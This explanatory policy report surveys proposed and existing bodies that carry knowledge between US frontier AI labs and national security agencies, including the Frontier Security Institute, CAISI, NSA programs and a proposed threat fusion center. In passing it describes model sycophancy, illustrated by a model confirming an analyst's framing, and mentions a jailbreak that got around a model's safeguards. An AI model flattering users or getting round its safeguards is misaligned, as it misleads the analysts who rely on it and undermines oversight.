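# Intermediary bodies between frontier AI developers and US national security agencies

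## The two sides and what each lacks

A few private companies, known as labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models in the United States, known as frontier models. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want to use these models, and Congress has to fund, oversee and legislate for that use, but most of the people who understand how the models behave work for the labs. Several organisations and policy writers therefore propose intermediary bodies to carry knowledge between the two sides. How much such a body could do depends on what each side lacks and why it cannot get it directly from the other.

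### The labs and their three audiences in government

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists five leading US labs: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It notes that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear weapons, and that the early internet came out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Modern AI did not originate in government research in this way, and by the report's figures, private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's government business, made the same comparison in *Cracking the Code*, a 2025 public panel at the Aspen Security Forum. She said that officials "had a seat at the table" while earlier technologies took shape, but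 that they do not have one now. Her point holds for the internet and GPS, though less well for electricity, which she also listed.

The usual collective term for the government side is the "national security enterprise", but its definition varies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June 2026 directive on AI, President Trump used it to mean the Pentagon (which his administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. That definition leaves out Congress, which is included in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the announcement that launched the Frontier Security Institute as a "translation layer" between the two sides. The difference matters because the executive agencies are the labs' customers, while Congress oversees those agencies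 and can regulate the labs, so advice that suits one may not suit the other.

The Pentagon wants, first of all, access to frontier models. Trump's memorandum calls for them to reach national security staff "without delay", and for purchasing rules that close the gap between what the public can use and what those staff can use. It also calls for assurance that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system on which troops depend. It orders special pay to attract technical staff, a reserve of outside AI experts, and, within 120 days, a training curriculum on what frontier models can and cannot do. These orders suggest that the agencies lack expertise in frontier models.

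The intelligence agencies want the same tools, but they also need information from the labs. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Aspen Security Forum that labs have teams watching how adversaries try to misuse their models, and that the government needs what those teams learn. Congress needs more basic help. After a four-day conference on AI with 22 members of Congress in May 2025, Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman who runs the Aspen Institute's program for legislators, said the fundamental question for Congress was where to begin. A year later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that legislators were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

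The labs need the government's help to protect their models and to judge what those models can do. *After Mythos*, a 2026 IAPS policy paper, calls for stronger defenses against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trump's memorandum offers roughly that kind of help, including threat intelligence, assistance with vetting staff, joint exercises in which testers play the attacker, and better security for data centers. To assess its models for nuclear risks, Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Egan and colleagues argue that a company could not do such work without government experts, because the government holds the information that would show whether a model's answer is dangerous.

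### A gap in both directions

Anne Neuberger states the problem most concisely in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay prompted by a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. Neuberger became the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) after Edward Snowden leaked its surveillance secrets, and later served as a deputy national security advisor to President Biden.

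She writes that labs do not understand classified threat intelligence or military principles such as proportionality, the rule in the laws of war that forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The government, she writes, does not understand the peculiar ways in which AI fails, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers to please the user. Sycophancy could hurt an intelligence agency. Suppose an analyst suspects that a convoy belongs to a missile unit and asks the model to confirm it. If the model agrees because of how the analyst worded the question, colleagues may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

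Neuberger applies this to the two uses at the center of the dispute. On surveillance, she explains that agencies must find some targets they cannot yet name, so they search data about many innocent people under some of the most complicated rules in intelligence. An engineer who has never seen those rules could mistake a lawful search for a dragnet. But she also concedes that the government may lawfully use data about Americans bought from commercial brokers, and that she cannot tell why the Pentagon wanted the flexibility to analyze such data with AI, since the FBI would normally do that work. The lab's ignorance therefore explains at most half of the disagreement over surveillance.

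Her second case, military autonomy, fits the argument better. Military doctrine does not require a human "in the loop", although military culture strongly favours one. A weapon without one must go through extra review to show that it is reliable and that its builders understand how it fails, but reviewers will not test for failure modes they have never heard of.

Neuberger concludes from the gap in knowledge that labs should inform the government's decisions but leave the decisions themselves to Congress and the courts. She thinks Anthropic overreached by pressing for restrictions beyond the law, and that a company that finds the law inadequate should try to persuade Congress to change it. But labs' limited knowledge of proportionality does not settle whether a supplier may decline to sell for a particular purpose, and better information sharing would not resolve that disagreement.

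People inside the labs describe much the same gap, though they have an interest in doing so because labs sell to the government. Mulligan, who joined OpenAI around the start of 2024, thought she was the first, or perhaps the second, person there with any national security background. Speaking of the Pentagon's contracts with labs, she said the government "doesn't know what it needs AI to do for it" and that the labs have a better idea. Her remark about elections is harder to discount. She said that after the 2024 vote, the officials whom labs had spent months briefing left, and for six months or more nobody was settled enough to brief. Labs can close part of the gap on their side by hiring former officials such as Chhabra, who came to Anthropic from the National Security Council. These hires understand how agencies work, but they don't bring current intelligence.

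The two sides already work together directly. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork, which Biddle sued to obtain, from contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision that sets up a two-way exchange. One researcher who spoke to Biddle described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. The provisions do not show that the two sides exchange useful knowledge, and many of the pages are heavily redacted. Still, anyone who argues for an intermediary has to explain what it would convey that these direct channels do not.

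### From Project Maven to the June 2026 directives

The first open break came in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI software to tag objects in drone footage for intelligence analysts. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*, and in June Google announced that it would pull out. On the Pentagon's side, an official wrote in a memo to about 50 colleagues, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*.

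Maven was partly a failure of translation. The software did not choose targets or order strikes, according to people familiar with the program, but a former Google employee recalled that colleagues heard "drones" and "machine learning" and quickly thought of targeted killing. The same former employee also spoke of engineers who felt "morally complicit" in work they disagreed with. Better briefings could have corrected the engineers' picture of the software, but would not have made a pacifist willing to help the military find people in video footage.

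The Pentagon responded by asking the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included technology executives, to propose ethical principles for military AI. (The trouble predated Maven. The board's *DIB Public Meeting Minutes* (2017) record its chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, speaking of a "large gap" with Silicon Valley thinking a year before the walkout.) Inside Defense reported that in October 2018 the board approved a nine-month "listening tour" of public meetings and expert roundtables. The study ended up lasting 15 months, according to the board's *AI Principles*, and included two public listening sessions at universities, three roundtables, a classified session to attack the draft, and advice from more than 100 experts, among them arms control activists and retired four-star generals. The board tied its proposals to the existing laws of war, and its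 first proposal was that human beings should remain responsible for what the department's AI does. The Pentagon later adopted five principles, according to American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

Neuberger wants a permanent version of this tour, which in her own judgement "successfully built trust". Google did return, as one of the four companies that signed contracts in July 2025, but only after seven years of commercial and political change, so it is unclear how much the tour contributed. The board gathered opinions about values and wrote them up once, whereas the standing partnership she now recommends, on how particular models fail, would need technical staff, access to unreleased models and new work with every release.

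By 2026 the labs and the government were working more closely together, but their relations had worsened. The Pentagon was using the labs' models on its classified networks, and in September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was about to remove Anthropic's models from all of its classified work. In June, Trump had issued two directives. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before other trusted partners receive them. NSPM-11, issued a few days later, ordered faster adoption of frontier models and security partnerships with willing companies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious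 AI Governance*, reads the two directives as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Early access and classified testing support that reading, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and the memorandum lists adoption first among its four policies, so the caution depends largely on labs choosing to cooperate.

### What translation means

In this debate, "translation" means turning labs' technical knowledge into forms that agencies can act on, and agencies' needs and threat knowledge into forms that labs can use. The Frontier Security Institute's *For AI Researchers*, a page from a preview of its website, covers the first half, stating that research results should reach military operators, policymakers and buyers in a usable format "without losing technical fidelity".

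A lab's researchers studying sycophancy might report how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. An officer deciding whether analysts may use that model needs to know which tasks the flaw would spoil and how to word questions to avoid it. A congressional staffer needs to know whether anyone checks for it. An agency, in turn, may know from classified reports how a hostile group plans its attacks. The lab cannot read those reports, but it could use a test scenario that reflects them without revealing any source.

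Translation differs from lobbying, which aims at a particular decision, and from selling, which aims at a purchase. A translator also doesn't impose binding rules, as regulators do, or settle terms between a buyer and a supplier, as contracting officers do. In principle, a translator has no stake in what the listener decides. The Frontier Security Institute draws some of these lines itself, with the slogan "Translation, not lobbying" and a promise of "no contracting incentive" in *Built for the decisions that actually get made*.

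In practice the activities overlap. Mulligan told the Aspen audience that OpenAI had to think creatively about which demonstrations to show officials, and that these covered drone development and the analysis of satellite imagery. The officials presumably learned something real about the model, but from a company that wanted their business. A nonprofit without products would have no sales motive, but it would still influence officials by choosing which findings they hear about first.

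### Three claimed causes

Why has the gap not closed by itself? The Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, another page from the preview site, offers three causes:

- Antitrust: labs cannot share findings with one another directly without legal exposure under competition law.
- Attribution: labs cannot speak publicly about a competitor's capabilities, or about threats that their own systems bring to light, because they fear being named as the source of bad news.
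- Capacity: the government lacks the technical depth, contracting speed and forecasting ability to keep up with new models.

The institute claims that each of the three causes alone would require a clearinghouse, a body that collects, processes and passes on information from several parties. This is a strong claim from an organisation that proposes to be the clearinghouse, and the three causes do not support it equally.

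Antitrust law applies to what labs tell each other. If it were the only obstacle, the Pentagon could still question each lab separately and combine the answers itself. On attribution, "cannot" is too strong. Egan and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic disclosed that people with few technical skills had used AI models in sophisticated cyberattacks, a very unflattering finding for a lab to publish about its own industry. Labs may well withhold worse findings, but the examples needed to show this are hard to get.

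The evidence is strongest for the government's weak capacity. Egan and colleagues describe a government "playing catch-up", and the hiring and training orders in NSPM-11 point to the same weakness. This doesn't prove that the remedy lies outside the government. Their first recommendation is to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with labs.

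The list also omits the secrecy rules that keep threat intelligence from most lab employees and the turnover of officials that Mulligan described. Its most awkward omission is whether developers want to disclose. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to weaken as its disadvantages to developers grow. Their example is Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, then took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Neither antitrust law nor a shortage of government experts explains that delay, and a clearinghouse that depended on voluntary reports would have had to wait too.

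## The bodies that exist and those proposed

Several bodies already do part of this work, and policy writers have proposed others. Who hosts and funds a body largely determines what it can learn from labs and agencies. A government office can receive secrets, but it has to hire technical staff on government salaries. A nonprofit can pay more and move faster, but it has to persuade labs and agencies to share information with it.

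### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, announced the institute on June 2, 2026. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

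The institute is based in Washington, and its mandate is to give the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions what they need to "acquire, govern, and utilize frontier AI". Program offices acquire AI by writing requirements and managing contracts, senior officials and legislators govern it by setting rules, and analysts, planners and commanders use it and have to deal with its failures. CAIS said that the institute would start with problems peculiar to national security: how to secure advanced models, how operators test and use them, and how AI is changing geopolitical stability.

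Isaac "Ike" Harris runs it. He spent 23 years as a Navy surface warfare officer, commanded the destroyer USS Ramage and advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security. He has also worked for Exiger, which assesses supply chain risk, and for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to ChinaTalk, a policy podcast that interviewed him, he was the committee's Republican lead on technology. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, is a former acting secretary of commerce. Aaron Frank, the director of research, is a computational social scientist from RAND, a research organization that advises the Pentagon. Susan Malandrino, who runs communications, advised the president of the international Red Cross federation.

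The Frontier Security Institute named 14 fellows in a press release after its launch. They advise on its assessments, wargames and briefings. Jim Olson was a CIA analyst for 34 years, and Alex Rubin, also a former CIA analyst, led the agency's analysis of Chinese technology. Gabby Carney led export-control policy on chips and AI at the Commerce Department. JC Herz has tested AI and autonomous systems for the Pentagon for more than 20 years. Joe Mait was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, E D McGrady designs wargames, and Nick Wissel commanded a destroyer. Todd Helmus and Rand Waltzman worked on influence operations or social media at RAND or DARPA. Sara Harmouch and Aaron Mannes specialize in counterterrorism, John M. Scott III in software supply chains, Peter Whitehead in space systems, and Dennis Murphy in US–China competition.

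None of the biographies of the 14 fellows and four leaders mentions a job at a frontier lab. Harris described the fellows as people who have "sat on the other side of the table", meaning in program offices, on committees and in the field. That experience should help the institute write things officials can use. But the government's clearest weakness is its lack of technical depth, and the institute will depend mostly on its parent, CAIS, for technical expertise. On the day of the launch, CAIS also named Devin Kim as its president. Kim had led work on research infrastructure and post-training tools for xAI's Grok models.

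Former officials do not bring their old access to classified information with them. They need a current clearance and a reason to see each piece of information. An organization that wants to store classified material needs its own clearance, and an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it. The institute did not announce such a clearance at its launch or when it named its fellows.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) funds the Frontier Security Institute, according to *The Team*, a page on the institute's draft website. CAIS relies on philanthropy, and one of its major donors has been the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The institute has the tax status of a charity, according to *Isaac A. Harris*, a biography published by FDD, a Washington think tank where Harris is also a fellow. FDD calls the institute "a CAIS organization", while the institute's draft site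 uses "independently governed affiliate". Neither page shows who appoints the institute's board. CAIS's other activities could complicate the institute's relations with at least one lab. In late 2026, CAIS's *Newsroom* carried an item headed "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company", about a campaign ahead of Anthropic's public share offering.

### The draft plan and what has come of it

The Frontier Security Institute's draft site, from about three weeks before the launch, gives the most detailed account of what the institute meant to do. It describes the institute as a clearinghouse and sets out four "lanes" of work, some of which have lasted better than others.

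The first lane, "Lab Distillation", is the most ambitious. The institute would combine findings from several labs, remove whatever identified the source (the draft calls this "whitewashing attribution") and give federal decision-makers a single synthesis. The synthesis might warn, for example, that models from three labs had learned to get around the same kind of security control, without naming the labs. Neither the launch notice nor the fellows' press release mentions pooling findings across labs or uses the word "clearinghouse". The press release instead offers "neutral-ground convenings" and closed-door analysis. These require much less of a lab, which can send someone to a meeting without handing over its test results.

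The second lane is a framework for testing frontier models against particular national security uses, designed to fit how the Pentagon buys and tests. The draft names Scale AI as the partner. Scale supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, holds Pentagon contracts and has sold a 49 percent stake to Meta, one of the labs. Kim used to work at Scale. Later statements still include testing, which the press release calls "third-party assessments," but they do not mention Scale as a partner. According to ChinaTalk's notes on his interview, Harris argued that national security evaluations look nothing like the coding benchmarks that labs optimize for, since nobody can run a negotiation with Iran ten times.

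Strategic deterrence, the third lane, concerns the effect of frontier AI on the balance between nuclear powers. The institute wrongly calls its work the "first sustained research program" on the subject. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published three volumes on AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020, and RAND published a study of it in 2018. The interest clearly comes from the institute's parent, CAIS, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. It proposed a form of deterrence in which any state that sought dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. (Hendrycks's co-author Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time.) The launch notice lists this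 lane under geopolitical stability, and McGrady's appointment fits it. Yet this is ordinary think-tank research, and much of it would need no private information from labs.

The fourth lane is a week-long certificate course for federal policymakers. The institute planned to develop it with George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government, and it was to teach AI policy, "not vendor tooling". The fellows' press release still promises a "curriculum for policymakers" but doesn't name the university.

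The Frontier Security Institute's *For National Security Leaders*, another page of the draft, adds two aims. One is to work out what new capabilities mean for mission planning and rules of engagement. The other is to map how a model gets from a lab into use through existing kinds of contract, and where it gets stuck. Both are closer to what program offices need than the deterrence research is, and both could begin with public information.

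The institute has published little. The draft Frontier Security Institute's *Research* page listed publications only as "Forthcoming", which is normal before a launch. Six months later, the founding notice was still the only item about the institute in CAIS's newsroom, and the fellows' press release names no finished study. Much of the planned work consists of private briefings, so the institute may have done more than is public. But outsiders have no finished synthesis to compare with what the labs themselves publish. The Frontier Security Institute's *Frequently asked questions* promise labs "validation that the labs can stand behind" and promise the government analysis free of advocacy. A few published assessments would show whether one document can meet both promises.

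### CAISI, the government's own go-between

The Commerce Department already has an office with much the same assignment. The department created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, after an executive order from President Biden, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

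The center lost the word "safety" from its name but kept much of its job. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. In a briefing paper for a January hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) described it as a hub of technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. The deeper checks are voluntary, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains, so a lab can legally refuse them.

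CAISI has a weak legal basis because one administration created it and another renamed it, both without an act of Congress. The House science panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the text that the House Science Committee (2026) circulated that month, the commerce secretary "may" study whether the center should become an agency of the department or move into an existing one. The study would also recommend any further powers and a funding level. The bill would therefore make the center harder to abolish, but it would leave the question of its powers to a study that the secretary could decline to carry out.

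A broader bipartisan House proposal that month would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A separate bill for the center has the advantage of not depending on the outcome of the dispute over state laws.

Money is the more immediate problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP added up the cost of the staff, computing power and programs needed for the center's assignments, and concluded that even a "limited" version, covering basic evaluations and baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

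Obernolte's bill provides $20 million a year, so the center could become permanent with less money than IFP's minimum. According to FedScoop, the committee approved the bill unanimously, and Obernolte thinks the sum should be higher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the committee that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and that this "does require resources". Advocates of a fuller center have proposed $84 million a year. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with labs could be worth more than twice that amount in total.

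By November 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the proposals to strengthen it mostly use the older one. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI can still brief agencies in private, but a congressional office that could once read its findings now has to request them, which requires knowing what to ask for.

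### The NSA and a proposed fusion center

CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, so it depends on other agencies for secret information about threats. The National Security Agency, which has that information, opened an AI Security Center in 2023 within its branch that works with defense companies on cyber threats. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

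IAPS wants the center to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and to the data centers that hold their model weights. Companies that chose to join would get the NSA's help in detecting and analyzing threats. This service would be narrower than translation but more concrete. An NSA analyst who recognizes a foreign group's methods in a lab's network records can tell the lab something that no nonprofit could. Labs would still have reason to hesitate, because their customers abroad may not like an American spy agency examining their supplier's networks.

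Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposed a more ambitious version. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center, where staff from several organizations would combine and analyze threat information. She wrote it after Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos model that spring because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. The idea was appealing because a lab had found the danger first, and the government had depended on that lab's willingness to report it.

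### The labs' own association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum as a joint body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it and use it largely to agree on methods. In 2025 the Forum issued technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. It published a paper on nuclear security in January 2026 and in March advised CAISI on the security of AI agents.

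The forum also speaks to Congress directly. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified on AI and critical infrastructure to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity two days after CAIS announced the Frontier Security Institute (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). A new intermediary therefore enters a field where the labs already have a joint representative.

The forum is well placed to explain how labs work, since its members do the work, but less suited to delivering news that embarrasses one of them. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange certain information about threats and vulnerabilities, which casts doubt on the draft site's claim that labs "cannot legally share" their findings.

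### Research centers on the RAND model

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is meant to combine outside talent with inside access, which usually trade off against each other. A private organization, usually a nonprofit or a university, runs the center under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor. Federal purchasing rules let the center see more government and company data than an ordinary contractor can, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must operate in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and not use its privileged position to compete with private companies. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center before renewing.

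RAND was the prototype. The Army Air Forces started it in 1945 to keep the civilian scientists who had helped during the war, and housed it at Douglas Aircraft. Douglas was also competing for military contracts, which soon made the arrangement uncomfortable, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

RAND's best-known early success began in 1951, when the Air Force asked it where to put overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues decided that this was the wrong question and instead asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack. They found that bombers based near the Soviet Union would be very vulnerable, so they recommended keeping them in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refueling. After a long series of briefings, the Air Force largely agreed. An ordinary contractor would have lacked the data for that study and might well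 have answered the question as asked.

During the Vietnam War, RAND's privileged access did not protect the Air Force from being told what it wanted to hear. In the mid-1960s, Leon Gouré used RAND's interviews with prisoners and defectors to tell the Air Force that bombing was wearing down the enemy's morale. Colleagues at RAND disputed his reading of the interviews, but it was welcome news to the Air Force, which was doing the bombing and paying for much of the research.

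The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization, proposes an FFRDC for AI under the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It argues that no federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. The laboratory would advance the science of AI, find and reduce security risks, support export controls, shape international standards and promote American AI products abroad. Promoting American products would conflict with the security work if the laboratory discovered a serious flaw in an American model, because it would have to publicize the flaw while helping to sell the model.

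The federation has also proposed a National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security, which would keep the work inside government. It would expand CAISI into a much larger center that has secure computing facilities and can give the White House emergency assessments. This would avoid the delay of setting up and staffing a new contractor, but the center would still hire under federal rules, a constraint the FFRDC is meant to escape.

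The cheapest option uses existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* suggested changes to how the government carries out Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarks and for "trusted partners" who receive certain models early. According to the summary in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors in the benchmarks, and no criteria exist for choosing the partners. The paper proposes that the Pentagon designate qualified FFRDCs to assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

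Existing FFRDCs have cleared staff and secure buildings, which a new nonprofit would need years to acquire. However, they may lack people who have trained a frontier model. Labs pay such people far more than an FFRDC can, and the purchasing rules do not change that.

### In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit

RAND supplied the government with advice, while two later bodies moved technology and money between the government and companies. These later bodies are closer to the present problem in one respect, because the companies they dealt with did not need the government as a customer.

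The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999, when it realized that much of the best information technology was coming from start-ups that had never dealt with an intelligence agency. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests government money in young companies, often alongside a contract to adapt a product for intelligence use. Its most useful feature for anyone designing a similar intermediary is its partner office, a small team inside the CIA. Staff there can read the agency's secret needs and write unclassified descriptions of them for In-Q-Tel to take to companies. They then help bring the resulting products into the agency.

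In-Q-Tel's best-known investment was in Keyhole, a mapping company whose software American forces used in the Iraq war in 2003. Google bought Keyhole the next year and turned its product into Google Earth. An outside panel that reviewed In-Q-Tel in 2001 judged the model sound but found that the CIA was slow to adopt the technology In-Q-Tel delivered.

In-Q-Tel's money would buy much less influence today, because an investment of a few million dollars gives an agency some say in a start-up's plans but almost none in those of a lab that raises billions.

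Secretary of Defense Ash Carter opened the Defense Innovation Unit near Google's headquarters in 2015 to connect the Pentagon with technology companies. At first the unit could make introductions but had little money and weak ties to the people who sign contracts. Within nine months Carter replaced its leaders and had the new ones report directly to him. The unit then adopted a faster way to buy prototypes. It publishes a short description of a military problem, companies send brief pitches, and the unit aims to sign contracts within a few months.

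Dozens of those prototypes have since led to production contracts, a better record than most Pentagon outreach has. But in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the unit lacked adequate measures of whether its latest strategy was working.

The unit's false start is the most worrying precedent for the Frontier Security Institute. Carter's first team had an office among the companies, good connections and the secretary's personal support, but it still struggled until it could spend money. The comparison is not exact, since the institute wants to inform decisions and has no plans to buy anything. But RAND had a sponsor that commissioned its studies, and In-Q-Tel had an office inside the CIA responsible for using its results. The institute has announced no such sponsor or office. Without them, it would have to find officials who want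 its work and have time to act on it, and find replacements when those officials change jobs.

The table compares the main types. For the proposed bodies, the entries describe what the design implies.

| Body | Host | Funding | Access to models | Access to secrets | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Security Institute | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Center for AI Safety | No agreement with a lab announced | None announced | Its own leaders and its funder |
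| CAISI | Commerce Department | Congress, plus a federal loan | Voluntary agreements with some labs | Through other agencies | Commerce secretary; informal reporting to the White House |
| NSA AI Security Center | National Security Agency | Intelligence budget | Depends on labs' cooperation | Direct | NSA director and congressional intelligence committees |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry association | Member companies | Through its members | No standing access | Member companies |
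| National AI Laboratory (proposed) | Private operator of an FFRDC | Commerce Department | By agreement with labs | Possible, if its sponsor arranges it | Commerce Department |
| AI threat fusion center (proposed) | Intelligence-run hub | Federal budget | Through participating labs | Direct, for cleared staff | The agency that runs it |

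## Sharing information between rival labs and classified agencies

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days.

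Another company's discovery prompted Lutnick's letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it, and the letter went out about a day later.

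Amazon, the government and Anthropic each had only part of the information. Amazon had the jailbreak, and the government had Amazon's account of it. It is unclear whether any third party had checked that account. Anthropic knew the models best and had itself slowed the release of Mythos that spring, but it complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it worked for some requests but did not defeat the safeguards in general. The technical details are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

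The legal basis was also in doubt. The Commerce Department relied on export control law, including the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether that rule covers a foreigner who types questions to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. A week later Anthropic reached an agreement with the government and restored access, leaving the technical and legal questions unresolved.

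Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. Lutnick used a different law, so he did not formally contradict the order. But a lab that had read the order as a promise would have learned not to rely on it.

Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, and concludes that they need a permanent channel for sharing information. Rasser wants a new agency, set up by law, that could check a claim like Amazon's and choose a proportionate remedy. Without such an agency, he argues, one company's untested claim about another can decide what the government does. Rasser explains the shutdown better, because a good channel would have given Anthropic the details but would not have limited what the Commerce Department could do with them.

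### Inside the proposed fusion center

Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would still fill a gap. She would begin with biological weapons because she expects models to give substantial help with them soon, and because labs and agencies lack the established ways of sharing information that they have in cybersecurity.

The labs would share several kinds of information with the center: patterns of suspicious user behavior, high-risk prompts and the model's replies, findings about what a model can do, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing it. They would also ask for advice when publishing something might be dangerous. They would withhold proprietary information and any user logs that identify people. Keeping users anonymous would be hard, because a long run of prompts can identify its author fairly well, and an analyst who reads an alarming prompt will want to know who wrote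 it.

Analysts would then compare the labs' material with classified reports. For example, a lab might notice several accounts asking about the same obscure piece of equipment but have no way to know whether this matters. An analyst who has read that a hostile government is trying to buy that equipment would see the significance at once. Hersman wants the center to bring together the NSA's technical skills and the CIA's analysts for this work.

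Getting the answer back to the lab is harder, because few lab employees are cleared to read classified reports. Hersman's main tool is the tear line. The analyst writes the full report, then adds a line and, below it, a shorter version at a lower classification that the center can pass on. In the example, the analyst might write below the line that labs should watch for questions about the equipment, without revealing how the government learned of the purchase. The center would also lower the classification of material on a schedule as it aged. For the most sensitive subjects, it would use one-time briefings, in which a named person at a lab hears one secret and gains no wider access.

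A small core of people would hold full clearances. Hersman expects it to stay small because clearing private employees is slow and only US citizens qualify. She also thinks it unrealistic to share secrets widely within companies that employ many foreign nationals. The cleared employees could easily become a bottleneck, since one of them might hear a warning but be unable to explain why it matters to the engineer who has to act on it.

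Labs and agencies would share costs and lend each other staff to get around government pay scales. A lab employee on loan would see rivals' weaknesses and then return to a lab that competes with them, a problem that Hersman's nondisclosure agreements would have to address.

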